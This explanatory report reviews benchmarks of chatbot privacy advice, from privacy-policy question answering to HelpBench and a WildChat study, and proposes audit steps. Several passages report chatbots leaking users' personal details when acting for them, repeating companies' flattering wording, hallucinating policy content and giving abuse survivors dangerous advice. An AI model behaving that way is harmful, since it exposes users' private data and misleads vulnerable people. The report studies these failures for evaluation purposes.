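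Improving a model's benchmark score doesn't necessarily improve its advice. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes further training that kept a small model's violations on CIMemories below 5%, compared with about 26% for the original model. The training addressed when to disclose information, so there is no reason to expect that it taught the model where to send a deletion request.

A model can also give good privacy advice but mishandle personal information. A chatbot with web search might find CalPrivacy's page and explain DROP perfectly. If the user then asks it to write to a company that isn't a registered broker, it might draft a deletion request that mentions a medical condition the user disclosed in an earlier chat. Graders who saw only the explanation would give it full marks, but the leak would still matter to the user, particularly as more people let chatbots send messages for them.

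Judging norms is part of giving good advice about whether to share something, so these benchmarks are relevant to questions such as "Should I send my landlord my bank statements?" or "How much should I tell HR about my divorce?" The answer depends mainly on who will receive the information and what they need it for, which is what CIMemories tests. Scores for judgment are probably a better guide here than scores for action, because the user wants an opinion and will do the sharing themselves. For example, GPT-5 might correctly advise the festival photographer not to send the picture to an employer, even though it often leaks images when it does the task itself.

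A good sense of privacy norms also helps a chatbot notice which issues to raise. If someone asks whether a period-tracking app is safe, a chatbot with that sense is more likely to mention that the company could sell the data, though it still needs facts to say who the buyers are. A sense of norms helps very little with questions such as "Does private browsing hide sites from my employer?" or "How do I delete my account?"

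The benchmarks favour easy cases, even where judgment matters most. Mireshghallah and colleagues discarded labels on which their simulated people disagreed, which makes sense for measuring serious leaks. But few people would ask a chatbot whether to tell a landlord about their blood pressure. They are more likely to ask about an irregular income or a recent separation, where disclosure might help or harm their application.

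## Tests of answers about privacy policies

Researchers were testing one kind of privacy advice, answers to questions about a company's privacy policy, years before ChatGPT existed. These answers are convenient to test because a grader can check them against the policy, for example by looking up whether an app's maker says it shares users' locations.

### Finding the right passage

Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues (2018) built *Polisis*, a system that splits a policy into short passages and labels each by topic, such as how long the company keeps data. Their question-answering tool, PriBot, labelled a user's question the same way and returned the passages that matched it best. PriBot quoted the policy instead of writing its own answer, so it couldn't invent anything, but users still had to make sense of the legal language.

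The researchers collected test questions from Twitter by searching for replies in which companies directed customers to their privacy policies, then tracing each reply back to the customer's question. One customer, for example, asked whether Evernote encrypts stored notes. Two of the researchers chose the passages that best answered each of 120 questions before seeing PriBot's results. PriBot's top passage matched one of their choices for 68% of the questions, and at least one of its top three passages did for 82%.

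Seven hundred crowdworkers also judged passages from PriBot and three simpler methods, one of which picked passages at random. They considered PriBot's top passage relevant for 70% of the questions, close to the researchers' figure. But they also considered the first random passage relevant for 37%, although it matched the researchers' choices for only 8%. Partial answers counted as relevant, which explains some of the gap, but users' approval is still weak evidence that an answer about a policy is correct.

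### GenAIPABench

Chatbots write their own answers, so graders have to check more than the choice of passage. Hamid, Samidi and colleagues (2023) built *GenAIPABench* to grade such answers and used it to test ChatGPT running GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI.

The benchmark has 32 questions about privacy policies, four on each of eight topics such as user control, security and legal compliance. For each topic, three questions came from published FAQs and online forums, and one came from an earlier study in which ordinary people asked about apps. The researchers asked all 32 about the policies of Uber, Spotify, Airbnb, Facebook and Twitter. Six more questions covered the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Two experts wrote the reference answers, each working on different policies, and then checked each other's work.

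Human graders scored every answer on five metrics: relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and reference (whether it cited the right part of the policy). Each metric was worth 1 point for success, 0.5 for partial success and −1 for failure. The researchers converted the total, which could run from −5 to 5, to a scale from 1 to 10:

score = (total + 5) / 10 × 9 + 1

They reported many of the results multiplied by ten, so that a perfect answer scored 100.

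This formula gives accuracy no more weight than clarity. An answer that addresses the whole question, is clear and cites the right section, but gets the section's meaning backwards, totals 3 points and scores 82. A correct answer with a wrong citation also scores 82, though it would do the user much less harm.

The benchmark handles gaps in policies better. In 58 of the 160 combinations of policy and question, the policy did not explicitly contain the answer. A chatbot was supposed to point this out and would lose points for filling the gap with a plausible guess. Facebook's policy had 15 of these gaps, and Uber's and Spotify's had eight each.

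To test consistency, Hamid and colleagues wrote or collected three paraphrases of each question. Some of these changed the meaning slightly. For example, "Does [the company] minimize data retention periods?" became a question about whether the company keeps data "for shorter times", without specifying shorter than what. A different answer to that version isn't necessarily inconsistent.

When the researchers supplied the policy, ChatGPT's median score was 100 for Facebook, 96.5 for Uber and 79.75 for Spotify. Bard scored considerably lower, with medians of 50.5 for Uber and 64 for Twitter. Bing AI was the most consistent of the three, and its median for the FAQ-based questions about Twitter was 100. Scores, especially Bing AI's, fell on the paraphrased questions.

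The chatbots scored highest when asked what data a company collects, averaging 8.99 out of 10 across all systems and wordings. The lowest average, 4.23, was for a question about restrictions on using data for particular purposes, which three of the five policies did not explicitly answer. Someone worried that an employer or an app might reuse their data would need this information. Wrong answers were often clear and on topic, so users would have had little reason to doubt them.

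ChatGPT got top marks on all the questions about the two laws. Bing AI's answers were also accurate, but it tended to cite web articles instead of the laws, and Bard never earned the point for references. Most of these questions were broad, such as who must comply and what the fines are. Explaining the fines under the GDPR is much easier than working out whether a particular data broker must delete a particular person's record.

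These scores are out of date because they describe chatbots from 2023, but one result still matters for test design. ChatGPT's median score for Uber was 96.5 with the policy and 91.1 without it, so the model had probably learned a lot about Uber's practices in training. The chatbots also sometimes cited outdated material even when they were given the current policy. A high score for a famous company can therefore reflect what the model learned in training, which won't help someone who asks about an obscure app or a policy that changed last week.

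### A policy for a company that doesn't exist

In *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies*, Pałka, Lippi and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of memory by inventing a food delivery company called Orderoo and writing its privacy policy. They were mainly interested in legal reform, and argue that the law should require complete policies even if these become too long for people to read, because software can find the relevant parts. Orderoo's policy therefore lists every purpose for which the company uses each type of data, the legal basis for each purpose and every recipient.

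In autumn 2023, the researchers pasted the policy into ChatGPT and asked six questions. They tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a short prompt and a longer one that told the model to rely only on the document and leave nothing out. They ran each combination ten times, five from each of two accounts. GPT-3.5 scored the same with both prompts.

| Question | GPT-3.5, either prompt (correct out of 10) | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt |
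|---|---|---|---|
| What data does Orderoo process about me? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| What does it use my email address for? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Who gets my location? | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| What data does it process on the basis of consent, and why? | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| What data does it share with Facebook? | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Does it share my data with insurers? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

No model could have read about Orderoo in training, so a correct answer had to come from the document. The researchers also knew exactly what the document contained, so they could easily trace errors. GPT-4 sometimes wrongly listed Cloud711, a fictional company in the policy, as a recipient of location data. Cloud711 receives every other type of data in the policy, so the model had misread the document rather than made up a name.

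The information needed to answer the questions about consent and Facebook was scattered throughout the policy, and the usual mistake was to leave some of it out. Telling GPT-4 to omit nothing didn't help. All six of its correct answers about consent came from the same account, and it gave none in ten tries on the other. Researchers using a single account could have reached quite different conclusions about GPT-4 depending on which one they used.

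The question about insurers tests whether a model will invent data sharing that isn't in the document. The correct answer was that there is no such sharing, and every run got it right. A chatbot that always denied sharing would also have passed this question but failed the ones about location and Facebook.

A plain "no" is correct only because Orderoo's policy is complete, so insurers don't get the data if they aren't on the list. Real policies aren't complete in this way, and Pałka and colleagues had never found one that met all the disclosure requirements they draw from the GDPR. When a real policy doesn't mention insurers, a chatbot can say only that it doesn't mention them, which is the kind of answer that scores well on GenAIPABench. A chatbot that gave its Orderoo answer about a real health app could falsely reassure someone.

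### Tests since 2025

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with six older tools, mainly on the policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Shein. The two models matched or beat the tools on most tasks. They also found substantially more contradictions in the policies than the older tools did. One of those tools, PolicyLint, reported five contradictions, all in Shein's policy and all false alarms.

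The researchers also had the models label an existing collection of hand-annotated policies. For statements about sharing data with other companies, 91.4% of the models' labels matched the human ones, but the models found only 70.8% of what the annotators had marked. Some of this gap may reflect the annotators' choices, since people labelling policies disagree with one another at similar rates. Still, the results suggest that a chatbot's list of who receives someone's data is more likely to be incomplete than wrong, as GPT-4's answers about Orderoo and consent were.

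Human answer keys also contain mistakes. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared people's answers about online shops' privacy policies with a model's and traced four of the differences to human error. One cause of these errors was overly long policies.

Tests of legal answers have also become harder. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests whether models can name the article of the GDPR or of Saudi Arabia's data protection law that covers a given matter. Some questions suggest a wrong article to see whether the model accepts it. Others have no correct article, such as one about a 72-hour deadline that appears in separate Saudi regulations, not in the law itself. To get full credit, a model has to reject the premise and say where the deadline appears.

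*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tests systems that look up relevant passages before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The systems typically produced fewer hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) on GDPR questions that required legal interpretation than on those about organisations' compliance duties. A question's difficulty for lawyers may therefore be a poor predictor of how often models get it wrong.

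None of these studies repeats GenAIPABench's full test on current chatbots. PrivaCI-Bench, by Li and colleagues, also uses privacy policies, but as examples of permitted data flows rather than as documents to explain to a user.

### A policy assistant with real users

In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) studied people who chose their own questions. They built PRISMe, a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to read the privacy policy of the website the user is visiting. The extension shows a green, yellow or red smiley and answers questions in a chat.

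The 22 participants, from two German cities, included students, IT workers and a data protection officer. All rarely or never read privacy policies. They explored the policies of the news site Focus and the payment service PayPal, compared four online bookshops that charged the same price, and then visited any sites they liked.

Participants asked 368 questions, and the researchers found problems in 60 of the answers (16.3%). In a later paper on the same study, *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) added retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to the tool and asked it 339 of the questions again. They told the new version to decline if it couldn't find enough support in the policy, and it answered 196.

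| Problem | Original version (368 answers) | With RAG (196 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had loaded only part of the policy | 13 | 0 |
| The answer left out relevant information | 12 | 5 |
| The answer was overly euphemistic | 12 | 0 |
| The answer was too generic | 8 | 2 |
| The model hallucinated | 5 | 0 |
| The tool lacked links or other web page content | 4 | 1 |
| The model misunderstood the question | 4 | 0 |
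| The answer gave mixed signals | 2 | 2 |
| The model drew a wrong conclusion from the right passage | 0 | 1 |

In one hallucination, the model claimed that PayPal undergoes external audits of how it anonymises data, but the policy contained no such statement. In another, it recommended a service that was worse for privacy. Other answers were merely useless, such as when a participant asked how the policy communicated something and the model replied that the explanation was "under the relevant sections".

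The RAG version had problems in 11 of the 196 answers it gave (5.6%), a much lower rate than in the original answers, but it declined another 143 questions. Declining was reasonable in 87 of these cases because the policy was vague or had no answer. In 13, the RAG version had loaded only part of the policy. The other 43 were mostly failures to find information that was there, including a passage about firewalls and encryption. Overall, it gave correct and faithful answers to 185 of 339 questions (55%), whereas 84% of the original answers had no recorded problem. This comparison isn't quite fair to the RAG version, because the researchers had accepted correct general knowledge in the original answers even when it didn't come from the policy. Still, a test should report how often a chatbot declines as well as how often it is wrong.

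Participants liked the original version, giving it an average of 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. All of them said the simpler language helped them understand, but the researchers didn't test whether they had understood correctly. Some participants noticed problems, and three were irritated by the flattering language.

### Faithful answers that mislead

That flattering language came from the policies. When a participant asked where TikTok would send their data, the model's summary read, "Your data is mainly shared within TikTok and with trusted partners". "Trusted" is TikTok's opinion of its partners, but a user could easily take it as the assistant's assurance that these companies are safe. The summary also doesn't tell the user who the partners are. A grader who compared it with TikTok's own wording might still find nothing to correct.

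A better answer would attribute the word "trusted" to TikTok and name the recipients, or say that the policy doesn't identify them. When a participant asked the original version who some "trusted partners" were, the model made up a definition that wasn't in the policy. The RAG version correctly declined to answer.

Hallucinations and euphemisms need different checks. A grader can catch a hallucination, such as an invented audit, by comparing the answer with the policy. But this comparison can miss a euphemism that the chatbot copied accurately from the policy. To catch a euphemism, the grader has to consider what an ordinary reader would conclude from the answer and check whether the policy supports that conclusion.

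An answer that is faithful in this stricter sense is still no better than the policy. European regulators' guidelines give "We may use your personal data for research purposes" as an example of poor practice because the kind of research is unclear. A chatbot can't make that sentence more precise without guessing. If a company denies collecting personal information in one paragraph of its policy and describes collecting email addresses in another, an answer based on either paragraph alone will mislead readers.

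An answer key based on a privacy policy can also go out of date when the policy changes. For example, Anthropic announced new training rules before *User Privacy and Large Language Models* came out.

The most serious problem is that companies don't always do what their policies say. One of GenAIPABench's questions asks whether a policy complies with privacy law. All five policies mention compliance with the GDPR, California's law or other rules, and Hamid and colleagues count these statements as answering the question. But the statements show only that the companies claim to comply, and regulators and courts decide whether they do.

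Suppose the maker of a period-tracking app promises in its policy never to share health data with advertisers, but recordings of the app's network traffic show that the company does share it. On a test of agreement with the policy, a chatbot that repeats the promise as fact would get full marks, while one that had found the recordings and warned the user would lose marks for contradicting the policy. Orderoo can't be used to detect this problem, because it is an invented company and has no practices that could differ from its policy.

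A chatbot that can't check a privacy claim, such as OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats, should attribute it to the company. GenAIPABench gives credit for citing the right section of the policy, but users can't tell from a citation alone that the promise is unverified.

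## Tests of advice on questions people really asked

Most people seek privacy advice because of a problem, such as a stranger posting a video of them, but tests built on privacy policies start from a document. Two studies from 2026 tested models on problems people had really described. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted HelpBench's questions from Reddit posts, and Kim and colleagues took theirs from people's conversations with a chatbot. Each team scored its privacy and security questions by the same method and reported results by topic, so the two kinds of advice can be compared more directly than in the earlier tests.

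### Fifty questions on each topic

HelpBench's questions come from a collection of requests for help described in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (Thomas, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to recognise such requests and used it to find about 4 million posted between 2021 and 2025. Scams accounted for 29% of them, access to accounts for 21%, and privacy tools and settings for 19%.

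Meiklejohn and colleagues worked from an earlier version of this collection. They drew 100 posts at random for each of nine topics and aimed to keep 50, giving 450 questions. Two topics are closest to privacy. "Privacy tools" covers VPNs, ad blockers, encryption, data deletion and Tor, a network that hides which sites a person visits. "Data concerns" covers worries about who collects, shares or can see people's data. One question in that topic is whether someone on the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel can still see a user's profile after the user hides and unmatches them.

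HelpBench has 50 questions on every topic, so its overall average gives scams no more weight than the rarest topic. The average measures performance across a range of problems, so a typical user's experience could be better or worse.

A model reworded each post as a question to a chatbot, and the researchers corrected the questions and removed identifying details. Rewording protects the people who wrote the posts and makes it harder for a model to do well by recalling a Reddit thread from its training data, although the researchers acknowledge that this recall could still happen.

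Six researchers, each with more than ten years' experience in the field, wrote a rubric for every question. One drafted the factual criteria, using support pages, their own tests and sometimes a model's first attempt, and a second expert on the topic checked them.

### How the points add up

One of the privacy questions is about Tor bridges, which are entry points to the network that Tor doesn't list publicly. The user asks how a bridge can hide their use of Tor if a government can request a list of bridges just as the user can.

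The rubric lists three facts an answer should include and two errors it should avoid. An answer earns points for each fact it includes and each error it avoids, so a complete and correct answer gets 21 points.

| Criterion | Complete answer | Answer that misses one fact | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is slow or difficult to get a full list of bridges (+5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says that software called pluggable transports disguises Tor traffic (+5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
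| Confirms that governments can find and block bridges (+3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Says governments can easily block all bridges (−3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says bridges do not conceal the use of Tor (−5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total out of 21** | **21 (100%)** | **18 (86%)** | **8 (38%)** |

The answer in the middle column omits the user's point that governments can get hold of bridges too. It could make someone in a country that punishes the use of Tor feel safer than they are. Its score of 86% on facts would still suggest a good answer.

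An empty answer scores 38% because it contains no errors. In general,

score = (positive points earned + negative points avoided) / (all positive points + all negative points)

so the score for saying nothing depends on how many of a rubric's points are negative. This complicates comparisons between topics. Another HelpBench rubric has 22 positive and 8 negative points for facts. A model that earned 80% of the positive points and made no errors would score 85% on that question and 88% on the Tor question. That gap comes entirely from the rubrics, and it is about as large as the gap between HelpBench's averages for privacy tools and security tools.

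The second rubric belongs to a question about destroying sensitive files. The user moves them into an encrypted folder, or vault, throws away the password and then shreds the vault. Moving a file into the vault leaves the original on the disk, where recovery software may find it. A sample answer began by calling the method "thorough" and never mentioned this flaw.

Meiklejohn and colleagues gave this answer 24 points out of 43, or 56%. It earned only 11 of the 30 points for facts but all 13 for delivery, a set of criteria about tone, length and clarity that the researchers added to the rubrics. Three of the delivery points were for putting the most important information first, and the answer earned them by opening with its false reassurance. An empty answer would have scored 18 points, or 42%, so an answer that scores in the fifties can be hardly better than an empty one.

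### What the models scored

The researchers asked each of 18 models every question five times. The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, scored 87%. Newer versions weren't reliably better, since Grok 4.20 scored three points lower than Grok 4.

Scams were the easiest topic, with an average of 88%, and moderation tools, such as blocking or reporting someone, were the hardest at 77%. The topics nearest to privacy and security fell in between:

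| Model | Security tools | Privacy tools | Data concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 79% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 81% | 76% | 81% |
| Average of all 18 models | 81% | 79% | 82% |

Despite these averages, 14% of all answers were poor, scoring below 65%. The researchers mention one in ten in their summary, but 14% is closer to one in seven. The share of poor answers was 7% for GPT 5.0 and 36% for Qwen 3. On 7% of the questions, every model averaged less than 65%, so a user who tried a different chatbot would probably have got another poor answer.

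The overall scores also mix knowledge with presentation. Qwen 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 both earned 83% of the positive points for facts. But Qwen 3 committed 86% of the delivery faults, such as giving far more information than the question needed, against 34% for DeepSeek 3.2, which lowered Qwen 3's overall score. The topic averages also combine facts and delivery, so models could know less about privacy than about security and still get similar averages if they explained privacy more clearly.

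Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. To check its scores, the researchers scored one answer to each question themselves. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96 for facts and 0.78 for delivery, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation for facts is impressive, but it would be the same if Gemini's scores were always five points too high. The researchers had also adjusted Gemini's instructions until the correlation stopped improving, so its scores might match theirs a little less closely on new questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models tested, but it did not rank first.

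### Advice that could put someone in danger

The worst failures involved abuse. When someone asked how to remove spyware, most models gave technical instructions without warning that an abuser might become violent when the spyware stopped working. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser could go to a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". When asked about stalking, some models dismissed possible location tracking as mere intimidation.

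These answers are wrong about the threat more than about the technology. The spyware instructions may well have worked, but the user needed to know how the person at the other end might react. A rubric includes this only if its author thinks of it.

Other answers recommended excessive steps. One model told someone who wanted stricter privacy settings on their payment apps to open an account at a different bank. Models also made unfounded assumptions about users. One described a divorce as "contentious" when the user had only asked about security.

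Meiklejohn and colleagues count some advice as poor because of its effect on companies. For example, they mark down advice to contact a named executive or shame a platform on social media, which they say is unsustainable if many people do it. That concern is reasonable, but a user whose harasser is still posting may care more about what works. Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, which receives complaints of this kind. Their affiliation matters because they wrote the rubric, and users and companies can want different things.

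### What people ask a chatbot

People may ask a chatbot different things from what they would post on a public forum. Kim and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of 3.2 million conversations with a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. After removing non-English conversations and cleaning up the rest, they had 1.7 million separate prompts. A vote among language models identified 14,727 of these (0.9%) as about security or privacy, and 2,239 fell under "data privacy and ethics".

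They then read 450 of the prompts, 50 from each of nine categories, and sorted them by what the user wanted:

| What the user wanted | Share of the 450 prompts |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 33.3% |
| Help with their own situation, such as a suspended account | 20.9% |
| A piece of work, such as code or an article | 13.8% |
| Help with a defence | 11.8% |
| Information about the model itself | 10.2% |
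| Help with something harmful | 6.9% |
| Unclear | 3.1% |

These percentages describe the sample, and would be different for all 14,727 prompts because the categories vary greatly in size.

Of the 46 prompts about the model itself, 27 were attempts to extract things like hidden instructions or access keys, and the other 19 were questions about the model's rules and limits. Most were therefore not questions in which a chatbot's maker has a stake. Prompts about the model were more common under data privacy, at 13 of the 50. Kim and colleagues give "Is our conversation/data being shared with someone?" as an example of a prompt that belongs in their collection, so people do ask chatbots this, but the study doesn't show how often.

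The same prompt can look different from a security and a privacy perspective. One user asked how to open incognito mode in Chrome on a device where their organisation had disabled it. Kim and colleagues classed this as a harmful request because the user was trying to get around a control. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the organisation, but the user might have been an employee who wanted to look up a medical condition without their employer finding out. The most useful reply would be that incognito mode wouldn't hide the search from their employer, and that they should use their own phone and connection instead. This would help the employee without getting around the control. A grader who only checked for a refusal might not notice whether an answer included this advice.

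### Quality and consistency

To test the quality of advice, Kim and colleagues chose 270 prompts that asked for advice or specific information, 30 from each category. Two language models wrote checklists for these prompts, and the researchers merged and corrected them. Five models then answered each prompt ten times, and three models scored every answer from 1 to 10, using the checklist as a guide. A score of 7 or more meant the answer was good enough.

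| Model | Average score | Prompts averaging at least 7 | Prompts answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 8.67 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.52 | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude 4.7 | 8.47 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 7.90 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 | 6.71 | 47% | 97.4% |

The three commercial models did best. Some of their lead may be due to web search, which they could use and which the researchers don't list for Qwen 3 and Llama 4. One of Llama 4's mistakes was reading "dox" (to publish someone's private details) as short for the antibiotic doxycycline.

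The last column shows how often a model's ten answers to a prompt supported one another. The researchers compared the answers in all 45 possible pairs, using the sentences that the judges had quoted as evidence for the checklist items. For each pair, a smaller model estimated whether each answer's sentences implied the other's. A prompt counted as consistent if the average estimate was above 0.5, even if the answers in a few pairs contradicted each other.

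Llama 4 was the most consistent model and gave the worst answers. This is a real danger for privacy advice, since a chatbot that always tells people they have a legal right to deletion will be consistent but wrong in much of the world. High-scoring answers can also contradict each other. When asked about the best permission settings for files, Gemini 3.1 answered once that the system applies them automatically and once that the user must manage them, and both answers scored above 9. A user who saw only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

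The judges' preferences also affected the scores. GPT 5.5 gave its own answers an average of 8.71 and Gemini's 8.24, while Gemini gave its own answers 9.11 and GPT 5.5's 9.04. Kim and colleagues averaged the scores from all three judges, but each model's average still includes its score for itself. Comparing each pair of models using only the third as judge avoids this. GPT 5.5 still comes first, but Claude moves slightly ahead of Gemini (8.32 to 8.24, as judged by GPT 5.5), so the order of second and third place depends on whether self-scores are counted.

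### Privacy scores beside security scores

On average, privacy and security scores were close in both studies, which weakens the case for assessing privacy separately. In HelpBench, privacy tools scored two points lower than security tools, and data concerns scored one point higher. In the WildChat study, the best model's score was 8.61 for data privacy, 8.79 for network and system defences, and 8.88 for application defences. Data privacy was the second lowest of the nine categories by this measure, but all nine scores were between 8.59 and 8.95. The judges' scores for the same answers differed by more than that. Gemini gave Claude 4.7's answers 8.84, while Claude itself gave them 8.24.

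These two studies found no large gap between their privacy and security topics, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots are generally much worse at privacy than at security. Chen and colleagues' 2023 test suggested a large gap, based on a few statements, but it was smaller and covered older models.

A security score can hide differences in privacy scores, even when the averages for the two topics are similar. The four models in the HelpBench table are within four points of one another on security tools, but their scores on privacy tools differ by as much as ten. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4 both score 82% on security tools but are three points apart on privacy tools. With 50 questions in each topic, differences this small could easily come from the choice of questions, so they justify little beyond publishing both scores.

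The topics also don't separate privacy from security. The question about shredding files is in HelpBench's privacy tools topic, although the user mainly wants to stop someone from recovering them without permission. A user who wants YouTube to remove a video of them posted without their consent has a privacy problem, but the question is under moderation tools, the topic with the lowest average. A question about whether someone's AirPods could be used to track them is under harassment. In the WildChat study, a prompt about the best privacy settings for WhatsApp is in the application security category. Mixing the two kinds of question tends to pull the topic averages together, so the real gap could be larger than the published one, but it could also be zero. Finding out would require sorting the questions again by whether the party the user is worried about already has permission.

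The checklist for the WhatsApp prompt has items on read receipts, profile photos, unwanted contacts and encrypted backups, but none on what WhatsApp itself learns about the user. An answer could therefore get full marks for privacy while covering only other users and never mentioning the company. That may be fair here, because the user gave the blue ticks that show when someone has read a message as an example of what they meant.

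Other criteria are well suited to a privacy test. The checklist for a prompt about detecting deepfakes includes warning users about uploading sensitive images to outside companies. The checklist for a prompt about which apps to disable on a Xiaomi phone gives credit for naming the ones that collect data and for leaving alone those the phone needs to work properly. The published averages don't show how many criteria are of this kind.

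### The hard cases the tests leave out

Someone who still expects privacy to be harder could object that these studies left out the difficult questions, which is partly true of HelpBench. Meiklejohn and colleagues kept only questions in English that a model could answer in one turn, and dropped any whose answer depended on a particular version of an app or operating system. They also say their scoring covers the accuracy of technical advice, and leave legal needs to future work.

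Each of these choices removes something that makes privacy advice difficult. Thomas and colleagues quote a post by someone who was frightened because their name was searchable on Spokeo, a people-search site, and wanted to know what to do. A good reply depends on where the person lives, but a single-turn benchmark cannot score the advice a chatbot would give after asking.

The chatbot could instead explain briefly how the options differ from place to place. That might lower its score under HelpBench's delivery criteria, because the judge is instructed to mark down "laundry lists" of options and actions that apply only in hypothetical situations. This is sensible for a question about one suspended account, where a long list would make the useful step harder to find. But when the right answer depends on something the user hasn't said, the longer answer may be the correct one. Nobody has tested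 how often the judge penalises such answers.

The reply is weaker against the WildChat study. Its data privacy category includes questions about privacy law, and its WhatsApp checklist requires instructions that match the current menus. Kim and colleagues also tested whether treating each prompt separately distorted the results. In 100 conversations, they found 171 prompts about security or privacy, only ten of which depended on what had come before. Most people seem to ask questions that make sense on their own, though these questions may still leave out things a good adviser would need to know.

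Still, it is unclear how well the study checked the law or the menus. The criterion "Reflective of current WhatsApp app menus" doesn't list the correct menus, so the judge has to know them or look them up. The judges could search the web, but they could still miss an error they shared with the model, and the researchers read only some of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers themselves. Of the 450 prompts they analysed, 16 were from people asking about the law in their own situation. Ten of these were about harassment and only two were under data privacy, which is another reason not to treat "legal" and "privacy" as the same thing.

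The exclusions also removed difficult security questions, such as how to lock down a phone running a particular software version. They plausibly removed more hard questions about privacy than about security, but neither study measured this. Restoring the missing questions might lower privacy and security scores by the same amount.

Some evidence shows how badly models can do on hard cases, though it concerns abuse and covers security as well as privacy. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions about partners who use technology to monitor, harass or control someone, taken from research interviews and online forums. One survivor asked, "If you uninstall an app, does it still have access to your data?" Experts graded answers to a sample of these questions from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots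 made for survivors of abuse. They found that 81% of the answers were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% lacked critical safety warnings. In eight cases, GPT-4o suggested a VPN to people worried about spyware on their phones, which would not stop the spyware from reading what was on the screen.

That seems to contradict HelpBench, where models averaged 82% on harassment. The models in the abuse study were older, which explains some of the difference, and its questions may have been harder. The two figures also measure different things. An answer to the Tor question that misses one fact gets 86% of the factual points on HelpBench, but a grader judging completeness would mark it incomplete. The same answers could therefore average over 80% on a rubric even if four out of five were incomplete.

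## Choosing questions and writing scoring rules for a privacy audit

How well a chatbot's advice is rated depends heavily on the questions and the scoring rules, so auditors should choose both before anyone sees an answer. For privacy advice, this takes five steps. Researchers have tried parts of most of these steps, often in tests of legal advice, but no published study appears to have combined them for privacy.

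### Step 1: Fix the claim and the users

Auditors should test a specific claim, such as that in January 2027 the free versions of three named chatbots give adults in California, Ireland and a US state without a general privacy law worse answers to privacy questions than to comparable security questions. A claim like "Chatbots are bad at privacy" is too vague to test, because almost any result could support it. The auditors should also decide what result would count against their claim, such as a gap of less than five percentage points.

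The wording limits what the audit can show. This claim doesn't cover teenagers or paid versions, and if all the questions are in English, the results will reveal little about people who write in other languages. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, studied this problem for people such as immigrants and international students, whose language may differ from that of the country they live in. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, without naming a country.

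When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed US rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or gave general answers, but the prompt's language still shifted the answers in the same direction. A Chinese speaker in Dublin could therefore get sound advice for the wrong country, and an audit in English would miss the problem.

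Most benchmarks define their users at least roughly, so that part of the step is common practice. Stating in advance which result would count against the claim is a proposal borrowed from fields such as medicine, where researchers often register their hypotheses before a trial.

### Step 2: Sample real questions and match them with security questions

Meiklejohn and colleagues took HelpBench's questions from Reddit, and Kim and colleagues took theirs from chatbot conversations, so real questions can be collected. Deciding which to leave out is harder. Meiklejohn and colleagues dropped posts that had no clear question, sought only emotional support or mentioned obsolete technology. Two researchers had to approve each post, and they also used an informal sense of what makes a good question. That probably improved the questions, but another team couldn't easily repeat the selection.

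Cleaning up real questions can also remove ones that a privacy audit needs. To build *LEXRUBRIC*, a Chinese legal benchmark, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the 2023 misconceptions test) started with more than 50,000 real queries. They filtered these partly for completeness and rewrote unclear ones that raised a valuable legal issue. Such a filter might remove a question about data brokers that doesn't mention where the user lives, although a good adviser would notice the missing location.

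By contrast, for *PLAWBENCH*, another Chinese legal benchmark, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had legal experts adapt 60 court cases into requests for advice and deliberately leave out decisive facts. This guarantees that there is something to ask about, but real users may leave out different facts from the ones the experts chose. Auditors could instead draw questions at random, keep the incomplete ones, and publish how many they excluded for each reason.

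Auditors should also avoid choosing questions by how well models answer them. In LexRubric, Chen and colleagues had three models of different sizes answer each question. If the scoring criteria didn't separate the models in the expected order, they revised the criteria, and if that didn't help, they dropped the question. Of 872 questions, 649 remained. This method could remove a privacy question that every model gets wrong, perhaps because they all learned the same outdated rule.

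An audit might use 160 privacy questions, 40 for each of the four kinds of claim: technical fact, company practice, law and judgment. Many questions involve several kinds, so the auditors would sort each question by the claim that matters most to the advice. At least half of the questions should concern a party that already has permission to hold the data, because security tests are most likely to lack such questions.

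Each privacy question then needs a security question of the same kind:

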